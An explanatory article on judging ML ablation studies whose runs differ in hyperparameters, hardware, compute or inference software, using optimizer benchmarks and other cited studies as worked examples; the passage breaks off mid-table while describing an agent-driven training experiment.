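# How far to trust ablation studies whose runs differ in hyperparameters, hardware or compute

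## What an ablation table claims and what can distort it

In an ablation study, researchers remove, add or replace parts of a machine-learning system to estimate what each part contributes. The term comes from biology, where experimenters remove part of an organism and observe what changes. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, applied it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. The results usually appear in a table, with a row for each version of the system and its score.

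Reviewers expect ablation tables. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025), a test of how well language models plan ablations, found that nearly half of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2023 and 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Reviewers have good reason to ask for them, because a new method usually combines several changes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a new network architecture that comes with a custom loss and new data augmentation. The headline result compares the whole combination with an older system, so it cannot show which change produced the gain. Most of the gain may come from careful tuning done alongside the new idea.

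### How to read a row

A model is a large set of numbers, its weights, and a training run is one execution, from start to finish, of the procedure that sets them. The computer starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that grows with the model's errors on the training examples. Researchers then test the model on examples it did not train on, and the result is the validation score. (Some tables report the loss on those held-out examples instead. Lower is then better, and every sign below flips.)

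A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before the run starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, or the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. A seed is the number that starts the random generator behind the initial weights, the order of the data and similar choices. Changing the seed moves the score a little even if everything else stays the same. Krishnamachari points out that keeping the seed does not guarantee the same score either, because parallel hardware may add up the same numbers in a different order each time.

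Each row of the table gives the score of one variant, a version of the system with a given set of components, and the reader compares it with a baseline row. Krishnamachari lists three designs. In leave-one-out, the baseline is the full system, the researcher removes one component at a time, and the drop in score measures what that component contributed. Add-one-in starts from a plain system and adds the components one after another, which gives a running total of gains. A component swap replaces the new part with a simpler or standard one, for instance a custom loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Some components, such as the loss, can only be swapped, since the system would not train without one. Of the 230 published ablations that Abramovich and Chechik collected, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one, although "ablation" literally means removal.

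Leave-one-out and add-one-in designs can produce different estimates of a component's effect when components affect one another. Leave-one-out measures the effect with all the other components present, whereas add-one-in measures it with only those already present.

Whatever the ablation's design, people read each row of the table causally. If the full system scores 76.0 and the system without the extra loss term scores 74.0, they conclude that the term adds two points. That conclusion compares the full system with one trained in the same way and lacking only that term, which the researchers may not have built. The two-point difference supports the conclusion if the two runs differed in nothing else that affects the score.

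A confound is any difference between runs, other than the ablated component, that can also change the score. *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a 2024 conference tutorial by Hermann, Hu and Mozer, gives the example of teacher X in school A and teacher Y in school B. Exam results from those two classrooms can't separate the teacher's effect from the school's, no matter how many are collected. The tutorial's machine-learning example compares an algorithm with tuned hyperparameters to another with untuned ones.

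### The four parts of a gap

It helps to write the score of a run as a function of everything it depends on:

$$S = f(c, h, r, \xi)$$

Here $c$ is the set of components, $h$ the hyperparameters, $r$ the resources (the amount of compute and the hardware), and $\xi$ the seed and any other randomness. The form follows *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), which treats a benchmark score as one draw from a distribution. In that model, a manual or automatic tuning procedure with its own randomness produces the hyperparameters, so two people who tune the same variant with the same effort can end up with different settings and therefore different scores.

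Let $V(c, r)$ be the score that variant $c$ would reach on resources $r$ with its own best hyperparameters, averaged over seeds. The researchers probably used hyperparameters that fell short of the best, so the tuning shortfall, $T$, is $V(c, r)$ minus the average score with the hyperparameters they used. The noise, $\varepsilon$, is the amount the particular seed added to or subtracted from that average. The printed score of variant A is therefore $V(A, r_A) - T_A + \varepsilon_A$, and likewise for variant B.

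One more piece is necessary, because A and B may have run on different resources. Pick a common reference $r_0$, say 100,000 steps on one type of chip, and let $R_A$ be what A gained or lost by running on $r_A$ instead of $r_0$. Subtracting one printed score from the other then gives

$$S_A - S_B = \underbrace{V(A,r_0) - V(B,r_0)}_{\text{component effect}} + \underbrace{(T_B - T_A)}_{\text{tuning}} + \underbrace{(R_A - R_B)}_{\text{compute and hardware}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)}_{\text{noise}}$$

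This is pure bookkeeping and holds exactly. The reader wants the component effect and gets the sum.

The tuning term contains a difference of shortfalls, so two badly tuned variants can still give a fair comparison if both fall equally short of their best performance, though this is hard to know. The comparison is distorted when one variant is close to its best and the other is far from it. The resources term works the same way. A slower machine may complete fewer steps before a deadline, and a machine with less memory may rule out the batch size that suits the variant, but the measured gap is still correct if both variants lose the same amount of performance.

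Unlike the previous two terms, noise has no preferred direction, so it shrinks when researchers average runs with different seeds. Averaging doesn't correct for a poor learning rate, because it affects the runs under every seed.

### An invented example

Suppose a team reports 76.0 for its full system and 74.0 for the variant without the extra loss term. The team spent months tuning the full system, then reused its learning rate for the reduced variant, where it was too high. The team also trained the reduced variant for fewer steps because it had to hand back the machine. Later, somebody reruns the reduced variant, fixing one problem at a time. For simplicity, assume that the full system has no tuning shortfall and that the noise stays the same throughout.

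| Run of the reduced variant | Score | Gap to the full system (76.0) |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 74.0 | 2.0 |
| With its own learning rate | 75.2 | 0.8 |
| With its own learning rate and the full number of steps | 75.5 | 0.5 |

The learning rate accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0 points and the missing steps for 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for the component before accounting for noise. If changing the seed alone can move a score by 0.5 points, a single run of each variant does not establish that the component has any effect.

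The distortion can also make a useful component look harmful. If the true effect is still 0.5 and the reduced variant has the same missing steps, but the full system now has the learning-rate shortfall of 1.2 and the reduced variant has none, the printed gap is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.4. This is less likely when the team that invented the component also does the tuning, but it happens easily when a third party adds the component to a system already tuned without it.

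Real tables can rarely be corrected this neatly, because nobody knows a variant's best hyperparameters for certain, and a search gives only a lower bound on how well the variant can perform. Still, the split lets a critic replace the vague complaint that "the runs were not comparable" with a claim that a few extra runs can test, such as "the reduced variant may have a tuning shortfall of more than two points."

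This kind of unevenness can arise without bad faith. Abramovich and Chechik looked at 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested missing ablations, and in 41 cases the authors included the experiment in their reply or a later revision. They run such experiments well after the main ones, often against a deadline and presumably on whatever machines are free. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) found that errors in setting up an ablation can lead to wrong explanations of which components contribute to performance.

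### The effect depends on the settings

The component effect in the equation compares each variant at its own best hyperparameters. The researcher could instead use one set of hyperparameters, a shared recipe, for every variant and define the effect as the gap under that recipe. In the invented example, if the recipe contains the inherited learning rate and both variants train for the full number of steps, the gap is about 1.7 points (assuming the bad learning rate still loses 1.2 points at full length). Both 1.7 and 0.5 are valid results. Deleting the loss term loses 1.7 points if nothing else changes, but only 0.5 if the researcher then retunes. A team deciding whether to keep the component mostly cares about the second number. If a table does not state its protocol, the reader has to guess which number it reports.

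Careful authors therefore state the settings under which their results hold. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 changes to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. It limits its conclusions to what holds "under a shared recipe" and concedes that sharing a recipe puts methods that need a different one at a disadvantage.

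*A scientific approach to improving model performance*, Google's guide to tuning, divides hyperparameters into scientific, nuisance and fixed. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter has to be optimised separately for each variant to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps the same value throughout, and each one adds a caveat to the conclusion. In an experiment on whether more layers help, the number of layers is a scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture. The activation function, the simple nonlinear operation between layers, can stay fixed if the experimenter is content with a conclusion about networks that use that function.

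The stated settings should also include resources and data. Krishnamachari warns that even a clean ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark and does not show that the component would help on another.

### When the settings cannot match

Keeping everything except the component identical across runs often prevents distortion. For some components, however, this is impossible, or the runs can be made identical only nominally.

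Optimizers are the clearest case. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, and each rule has its own natural scale. Google notes that the learning rates that work well for Adam and Nesterov momentum, two common optimizers, typically differ by several orders of magnitude. It advises treating them as different hyperparameters, even though they share a name and do similar jobs. Weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers separately and found a best weight decay of about 0.6 for one called Lion, against about 0.1 for the widely used AdamW. A table that lists 0.1 for both looks matched, but Lion's weight decay is well below its best value.

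Differences in compute can also distort a comparison. Suppose a larger layer makes every step take 25% longer. In the time the baseline needs for 100,000 steps, the new variant completes 80,000. The researcher can match the number of steps or the training time, but not both, and the choice may decide which variant looks better. The choice matters less when the slowdown is small. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers mainly by how much training text each needed to reach a given loss, reasoning that a good implementation can keep the extra computation per step below 10% even for the heavier optimizers in their set.

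Hermann and colleagues recommend giving both variants the same starting weights where possible, which removes one source of difference, but this requires the two to have the same architecture. If an ablation removes a layer or changes its shape, the same seed no longer produces the same initial network.

### Haphazard is not random

Differences in settings between runs should average out if somebody assigned the settings at random. Otherwise, the settings usually differ for a reason, and that reason tends to be related to the component being tested, because the full system gets more attention and better machines than the ablations.

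If the slow machine in the invented example lowers either variant's score by 0.3 points, putting all the reduced runs and no others on it makes the gap 0.3 points too large, however many runs there are. If a coin toss assigns each run to a machine, both variants get the same share of slow runs on average. With ten runs of each variant, chance imbalance typically still shifts the gap by about 0.07 points. Randomising thus turns the bias into noise, which more runs reduce. Running both variants equally often on each machine is better still. Statisticians call this design blocking, and Krishnamachari recommends it together with a shuffled order of runs.

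Bouthillier and colleagues advise randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the search for hyperparameters. If every repeat uses hyperparameters from the same search, any luck in that search affects them all, and averaging doesn't remove it. For ablations on a limited budget, Fostiropoulos and colleagues likewise found that only random sampling of hyperparameters gave reliable estimates of a method's top and average performance. These two measures can lead to different conclusions, because a variant that works only within a narrow range of learning rates will do badly on average over random draws, even if its best result equals its rival's.

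Randomly assigning machines and learning rates to runs guards against confounding only if each row has several runs. With only one run, a row still gets a single machine and learning rate, and the confound is as large as if somebody had chosen them. The only protection left is to find out which settings each row had.

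## Checking how each run was tuned

To find out which settings a row had, an auditor usually has to read the appendix, the figure captions and, if the team released it, the code. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong, and each row needs its own answers:

1. Who chose the hyperparameters, and for which variant?
2. Which hyperparameters did they search, and over what range?
3. How many trials did this variant get?
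4. How long did each trial run, compared with the final run?
5. Did the best value lie at the edge of the range?

The answer to the first question is sometimes enough to judge the tuning. *FON* (2026) introduces a language model that avoids the Transformer step whose compute grows fastest with text length. All the models in its comparison use one set of hyperparameters, chosen while the new model was being developed, and the paper states that "any bias favoring FON was not removed". It adds that the older models do about as well as the literature reports for their size. This is somewhat reassuring, though the published scores may also come from light tuning.

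The number of trials matters even when a team tunes every variant. Suppose a tenth of the search range gives near-best results and the team samples settings at random. The chance that at least one trial lands in that tenth is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, with five trials and 88% with twenty. A baseline tuned with five trials is therefore much more likely to miss its near-best results than a new method tuned with twenty.

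If the best value is at the edge of the range tried, the search stopped too early. If a team tries learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 and the last one wins, 0.008 might do better. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a study of training language models in two stages, handles this well. It started with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, widened the grid whenever the best value was on an edge, and then tried values in between.

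### Which way the bias runs

Suppose the team searched thoroughly for the full system A, found its best hyperparameters $h_A^*$, and reused them for the reduced variant B. Write $\bar f(c,h)$ for the score of variant $c$ with hyperparameters $h$, averaged over seeds, with the same resources for every run. B's score with its own best hyperparameters cannot be lower than its score with borrowed ones:

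$$V(B) = \max_h \bar f(B,h) \;\ge\; \bar f(B,h_A^*)$$

The difference between the two sides is B's tuning shortfall, $T_B$, so the printed gap is on average

$$V(A) - \bar f(B,h_A^*) = \underbrace{V(A) - V(B)}_{\text{component effect}} + \underbrace{T_B}_{\ge\, 0}$$

Settings inherited from the full system can make a component look more important than it is, but never less. In a leave-one-out table, every reduced row inherits those settings, so the table can overstate the importance of every component.

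The bias reverses and favors the baseline if the team tuned the plain system and kept its settings after adding the component. *What Survives the Reset* chose its hyperparameters for models that start from random weights, which is the baseline condition, so any bias should run against the models with earlier training. A gain despite that disadvantage is more convincing than one from hyperparameters tuned only for the new method.

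| What the search was for | Which variant falls short | Printed gain from the component |
|---|---|---|
| The full system; reduced variants reuse its settings | The reduced variants | Too large |
| The new method; the baseline keeps default or copied settings | The baseline | Too large |
| The plain system; the extended one reuses its settings | The system with the component | Too small |
| Some unrelated system | Either or both | Too large or too small |

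The first three rows assume that the favoured variant was tuned well. If not, the settings borrowed from it might happen to suit the other variant better.

The algebra gives the direction but not the size, which depends on how far the component moves the best settings and how quickly the score drops as a run's settings get further from them. I expect a new optimizer or normalisation layer to move the best learning rate more than a data filter, but only experiments can show how much.

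### Old baselines that caught up

Several groups have tuned an old baseline as carefully as its successors and found that much of the reported progress disappeared. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) used a large automatic search to tune several network designs. Once the LSTM, a design from 1997, was suitably protected against memorising the training data, it beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper.

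Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig did the same for optimizers in 2021. Wen and colleagues summarise that study as showing that unequal tuning can account for most of the claimed speedups. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 survey of optimizers for large language models, Ranganath notes that papers still differ in tuning effort, model size, data and hardware, which makes it hard to tell where a reported gain comes from.

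### Eleven optimizers with a search each

The most detailed measurements for language models come from Wen and colleagues. They ran their eleven optimizers, with AdamW as the baseline, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (weights). They used one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of training text. The Chinchilla amount is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common estimate of how much text makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

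They tuned each optimizer by coordinate descent, starting close to the settings in the paper that proposed it. They tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. Then they moved to the next hyperparameter, repeating the cycle until no single change helped. This is far more tuning than most baselines get, but it can miss a better combination that requires changing two settings at once.

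Wen and colleagues had enough compute to run the full procedure for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they mainly used a formula fitted to the smaller models to predict the best settings.

One of these searches shows how much worse a baseline can perform when it is only lightly tuned. AdamW on a 300-million-parameter model started at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, brought the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately, reached 3.224. The gap between the tuned optimizers is therefore about 0.04. Comparing Muon with AdamW's starting configuration would have given a gap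 of 0.074, even though that configuration already used the best learning rate on the grid.

The learning rate can matter more. Many optimizer papers had copied a training recipe from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues retuned only that number for a model with 100 million parameters, and the baseline, AdamW, reached the same loss with as little as half the text, a speedup of up to 2. Several papers that used this recipe or a similar one had claimed a speedup of 2 for their own optimizer. A poorly tuned baseline may account for all of that gain.

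Wen and colleagues remeasured the speedups by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text. They used the curve to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, then divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used. No speedup exceeded 1.4. The table compares four of the original claims with the new measurements.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | How the original paper set AdamW's learning rate | Speedup in Wen and colleagues' tests |
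|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Tuned, but on incompletely shuffled data | None of note below 0.5 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2 | Similar baseline to Sophia's | Small; under 1.2 on average for optimizers of its type |
| Muon (version by the Kimi team) | 2 | 0.0008 to 0.0009, which Wen and colleagues consider low | About 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4 | Separate search for AdamW | 1.2 to 1.3 at 0.3 and 0.5 billion parameters |

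The Soap paper's claim came closest, and that paper had given AdamW its own hyperparameter search. Four optimizers are too few to prove that tuning caused the difference, and the papers also differed in data and training length, but the pattern matches the algebra.

Sophia tuned its AdamW baseline, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Later papers with properly shuffled data could not safely copy that learning rate, because a search is only valid for the code and data it ran on. The first version of the Mars paper included a warning of this when it reported that AdamW improved significantly at a learning rate of 0.003.

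Like Lion, Kron needs an unusually high weight decay. Its best value is about 0.5, which Wen and colleagues call crucial for Kron to beat AdamW at all. Giving every optimizer identical settings would therefore not have solved the problem, because the conventional value of 0.1 would have hidden Kron's gain.

### Small mistakes against small gaps

The published sweeps also show how steep the penalties are. For AdamW on the 130-million-parameter model with the Chinchilla amount of text, the best learning rate was 0.008, with a loss of 3.529. These are the results of changing one setting at a time:

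| Change to AdamW's best settings | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate doubled | 3.538 | 0.009 |
| Learning rate halved | 3.550 | 0.021 |
| Batch size doubled | 3.611 | 0.082 |
| Learning rate quadrupled | 7.781 | training failed |

With their own best settings, AdamW and the five other optimizers that adjust each weight separately scored between 3.529 and 3.552. Halving one learning rate worsens the result by about as much as that 0.023 spread. Muon reached 3.464, a lead of 0.065 over AdamW, and giving AdamW the wrong batch size would by itself more than double that lead.

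A poorly tuned learning rate can also change how optimizers rank. On a 520-million-parameter model trained with eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, Soap reached a lower loss than Mars, 2.899 against 2.906. With double its best learning rate, Soap's loss was 2.906, the same as Mars's.

Settings carried over from a smaller model are also suspect. The learning rate of 0.008 that was best for AdamW at 130 million parameters made training fail at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues found that the best values of four AdamW hyperparameters (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size) shifted with scale, whereas for Muon only the best learning rate did. A team that retunes only the learning rate for each new model size therefore follows the same procedure for both optimizers but leaves AdamW further from its best settings.

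The list of questions includes trial length because early results can mislead. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during that phase, sometimes more than once. Curves can also cross when the optimizer stays the same, since a different weight decay can make the loss fall faster at first but level off at a higher value. Someone who picks hyperparameters from short trials or half-finished runs may therefore choose values that do best early in training rather than at the end.

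The audit also applies to Wen and colleagues' own work. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best learning rate in their published AdamW sweep (0.002) is the lowest value tested, and the best weight decay (0.2) is the highest, so values outside the sweep might have improved AdamW somewhat. The Muon sweeps at that size contain only one or two learning rates. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, AdamW reached a final loss of 2.752 and Muon 2.748. The 0.004 gap is barely larger than the error of up to 0.003 that Wen and colleagues found when they checked their formula's AdamW settings against a full search.

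So the finding that the large claimed speedups shrink under proper tuning looks solid, but the remaining advantage of 1.1 at the largest size and data amount could be partly or wholly a matter of tuning. (A similar benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below Mars, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to smaller batches.)

### Equal searches that miss the important setting

A team can search equally hard for both variants and still leave out the hyperparameter that decides the comparison. A recent case concerns "pre-pretraining", in which a language model trains on synthetic data before any text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used patterns from simulated grids whose cells change according to random rules. It searched over learning rate and weight decay for both the new method and the baseline and used the best values for each, which is careful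 work by the usual standards.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, then looked at the random numbers from which training starts. With the original starting scheme, they reproduced a 5.4% gain from this kind of data in perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They then reduced the spread of the initial token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, from 1 to 0.02. The runs with and without this data both improved, but the baseline without it improved more, and the gap closed.

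Both variants used the same starting scheme, so a reader comparing their settings would have found nothing wrong. The scheme was a nuisance hyperparameter, and its fixed value hurt one variant more than the other. The second question on the list is meant to catch this, but an auditor has to ask both what the search covered and what it left out, and there is no complete list of hyperparameters it could have left out.

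Some gains remained after retuning. Stern and colleagues chose the best starting scheme for each method separately and gave pre-pretraining extra compute. Pre-pretraining still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by one billion.

### An optimizer row that changes more than the optimizer

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ablates the main components of its model, which makes predictions from spreadsheet-like tables. Each variant changes one component of a reference model and trains for 280,000 steps. One variant replaces Muon with AdamW, and Qu and colleagues credit Muon with about 100 Elo points. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

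The AdamW variant also differs from the reference model in its learning rate, which is 0.0001 instead of 0.0008, and in its weight decay, which takes the regular form instead of a modified one. The weight decay probably matters little, since Qu and colleagues tried several kinds and found none clearly better. The learning rate is a bigger concern. They write that Muon worked better with higher rates, so they evidently tried several for it, but they took AdamW's rate from the previous version of the model, which had a different architecture, different synthetic training data and larger batches.

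This version of Muon rescales its updates by a rule that, according to Wen and colleagues, roughly matches the size of AdamW's. With a learning rate one-eighth of Muon's, AdamW was therefore taking much smaller steps. Using the same learning rate for both would not have been right either.

In the equation, AdamW's shortfall is unknown and Muon's is probably small, so the 100 points are more likely too high than too low. The comparison shows that Muon with its learning rate and weight decay beats AdamW with the old settings on these datasets, which is useful to anyone who would otherwise reuse those settings. It can't show how many of the 100 points come from Muon itself. Some advantage would plausibly remain if AdamW were well tuned, since Wen and colleagues found that Muon still beat a well-tuned AdamW on small models, but those were language models, so the result may not apply here.

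Training AdamW at 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0008 would do much to settle the question. Qu and colleagues report about 20 days on one H100 chip for 500,000 steps of the first training stage, so each ablation run of 280,000 steps should take about 11 days and all three about 34, compared with 24.5 days for training the final model. That much computing time explains why a careful team might borrow a learning rate, but a single extra run at 0.0004 would show whether AdamW had much room to improve.

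*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of learning rates in its ablation, 0.0003 for Muon and 0.0001 for AdamW. Here, AdamW needed the lower rate to train stably, so a large shortfall is less likely. In Wen and colleagues' AdamW sweeps at 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the best learning rate was a quarter of the one at which training failed. If AdamW failed at 0.0003 in Zhu and colleagues' model, its best rate might be about 0.0001, although 0.0002 would still have been worth trying.

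## Checking the hardware, the compute budget and the stopping rule

Two rows of an ablation table with equally good hyperparameters can still score differently because their models were trained on different machines or for different lengths of time. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, which mostly adds noise. Hardware also determines how many training steps fit into a time limit, and researchers tend to choose settings that suit their machine, above all the batch size. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but not the other two effects. For each row, an auditor therefore needs the type and number of chips, the software versions, the batch size, the number of steps and the rule that ended training.

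### Rounding differs from run to run

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which the machine rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A GPU, the parallel processor on which most models train, splits a sum among many threads and may add their results in whatever order they finish. Some libraries also time several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the previous step's weights, so the runs drift apart.

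In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier 16 times on the same type of GPU with the same software. They fixed the seeds for the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a wider gap than the 0.8-point improvement another paper had claimed over the same network. On pictures of camels alone, it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 84% did not know or were unsure whether runs with fixed seeds vary in this way.

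The 2.9-point range was the largest among the six networks they tested. If the scores follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found less variation in overall accuracy: with fixed seeds, their standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.31 points. They also trained the same networks on three types of GPU. These are the average accuracies of ten runs each, with seeds left free to vary:

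| Network and image dataset | P100 | RTX5000 | V100 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 62.28% | 62.24% | 62.03% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.33% | 93.34% | 93.32% | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.37% | 73.30% | 73.42% | 0.12 |

Given the spread between runs, chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Rounding therefore belongs mainly to the equation's noise term, at least for image classifiers like these. When two rows each have ten runs and the same number of steps, a difference in GPUs is, on its own, a weak objection to comparing them.

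Giving both variants the same seed does not remove this noise. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the V100 runs had a standard deviation of 0.25 points when everything varied and 0.28 when the seeds were fixed. Pairs of larger networks trained with identical seeds disagreed on 14.7% of test images, about as often as pairs that differed only in their seeds.

Researchers can make a run repeat exactly. TPUs, Google's AI chips, did so once the seeds were fixed. On GPUs, the software settings that force exact repetition added between 1% and 111% to the computing time of ten common networks, and one network with large filters took seven and a half times as long on the oldest GPU. Exact repetition is valuable for finding bugs but does little for an ablation. Repeating a run gives the same draw from the distribution of results, and the two variants still get different rounding errors because changing a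 component changes the calculation.

### A baseline retrained on another chip

In their study of changes to the Transformer, Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, on Nvidia A100 GPUs. They kept the code, hyperparameters, data order and amount of text the same as on their main accelerator, whose maker they do not name. Average accuracy over 12 tasks was 0.4821 on the A100s and 0.4820 on the main accelerator.

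Scores on single tasks changed much more. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 0.029 higher on the A100s, and accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, was 0.021 lower. (The paper's discussion of limitations puts the largest change at 0.025, but its table shows 0.029.) The validation loss was 0.015 higher on the A100s. That is more than half the 0.023 spread that separated AdamW from the five similar optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests, although the two studies measured loss on different text.

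The near-perfect match in the average is partly luck. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0021. If the A100 run and the original run each vary by that much, independently of each other, the 95% range for the true offset between the machines is

$$0.0001 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.0021 \approx 0.0001 \pm 0.006$$

An offset of 0.005 in either direction would fit the data, which is as large as the gain Zhao and colleagues measured for several of their changes. The range is actually wider, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The shared seed might narrow the range, but Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't do so by much. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.002 would take about eight runs on each machine, and each run occupied eight accelerators for 16 hours.

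A small offset would not affect comparisons within Zhao and colleagues' own table, because every row ran on the same kind of accelerator and a common offset cancels. The A100 run helps show whether the results hold on other hardware, but it covers only the baseline, so it does not test whether a component has the same effect on both chips. The paper also lists 32 attention heads (units that look up related words in parallel) for the main baseline but 16 for the A100 version. This is probably an error in the description, because Zhao and colleagues call the code bit-identical, but the configuration files would settle it.

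### Faults that every rerun repeats

Some hardware differences come from software bugs on one kind of chip. Niimi (2026), in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-bit Index Range*, found that PyTorch on Apple GPUs could return wrong results without warning when a batch of matrix multiplications involved more than $2^{32}$ numbers, about 4.3 billion. An ordinary attention calculation with 32 heads and 4,096 tokens reaches exactly that limit at a batch size of eight and exceeds it at nine. An ablation that changes the batch size or the number of heads could therefore have wrong results in one row of its table and correct results in the others.

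A second Mac with a different chip reproduced the same wrong values, while an A100 gave correct results in all 2,530 runs. In a three-class sentiment classifier, one oversized batch corrupted a third of the outputs, but accuracy fell by only 7 points, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect of a weak component. More seeds would not have exposed the fault. Niimi found it by comparing the results with a more precise calculation on the CPU. Splitting the classifier's batch into smaller pieces gave correct outputs.

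### The machine that scores the models

The hardware used to test a model, which may differ from the hardware used to train it, can affect the results in the table too. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the same trained models on five clusters with different GPUs. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model's score varied by up to 8 percentage points between clusters and another's by up to 6, even though each score was an average over several runs.

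Part of that variation is probably chance. Similar models in the study had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs on this test. If each average covers ten runs, the study's usual number for AIME'24, the highest and lowest averages from five identical clusters would typically differ by 4 or 5 points. Switching testing programs on the same GPU also lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, while the other model tested stayed at 26.6%.

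In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters solved 78.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with the reference engine and 61.9% with another engine, Ollama. Hidden defaults caused most of the gap. Ollama penalised the model for repeating words, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra marker to the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points in a separate test.

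Differences in rounding and speed optimisations remained after these corrections, but their effects were smaller and had no consistent direction. Changing one of them moved a score by as much as 3.5 points, or seven questions, on a 198-question science test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, even within a single engine, using a different attention routine changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

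Using one engine for the whole table removes most of this problem, but that engine can still distort a comparison between variants that expect different prompt formats. Ollama's defaults lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by ten points but hardly affected Qwen3 4B, whose prompts don't use the extra marker. Readers often can't check for this. Among 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine. This is still one of the easiest distortions to fix, because a team that kept its trained weights can score every row again without retraining.

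### Faster GPUs under a time limit

If every run gets the same number of minutes, a variant run on a faster chip gets more training. A 2026 experiment by SkyPilot, which makes a tool for launching computing jobs, shows this effect. The company says it tested autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a training program, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the changes that help. The agent had 13 Nvidia H100 GPUs and three of the faster H200s, and submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours.

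A step took about 283 milliseconds on an H100 and 263 on an H200. In 300 seconds, that allows

$$\frac{300}{0.283} \approx 1{,}060 \text{ steps on an H100} \qquad \frac{300}{0.263} \approx 1{,}141 \text{ steps on an H200}$$

The H200 runs therefore got 7.6% more steps (the agent estimated 9%). The score was validation loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Identical settings scored about 0.005 better on the H200, which is more than the agent gained in any phase of its search after the first:

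| Change | Improvement in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Initial hyperparameter search | 0.022 |
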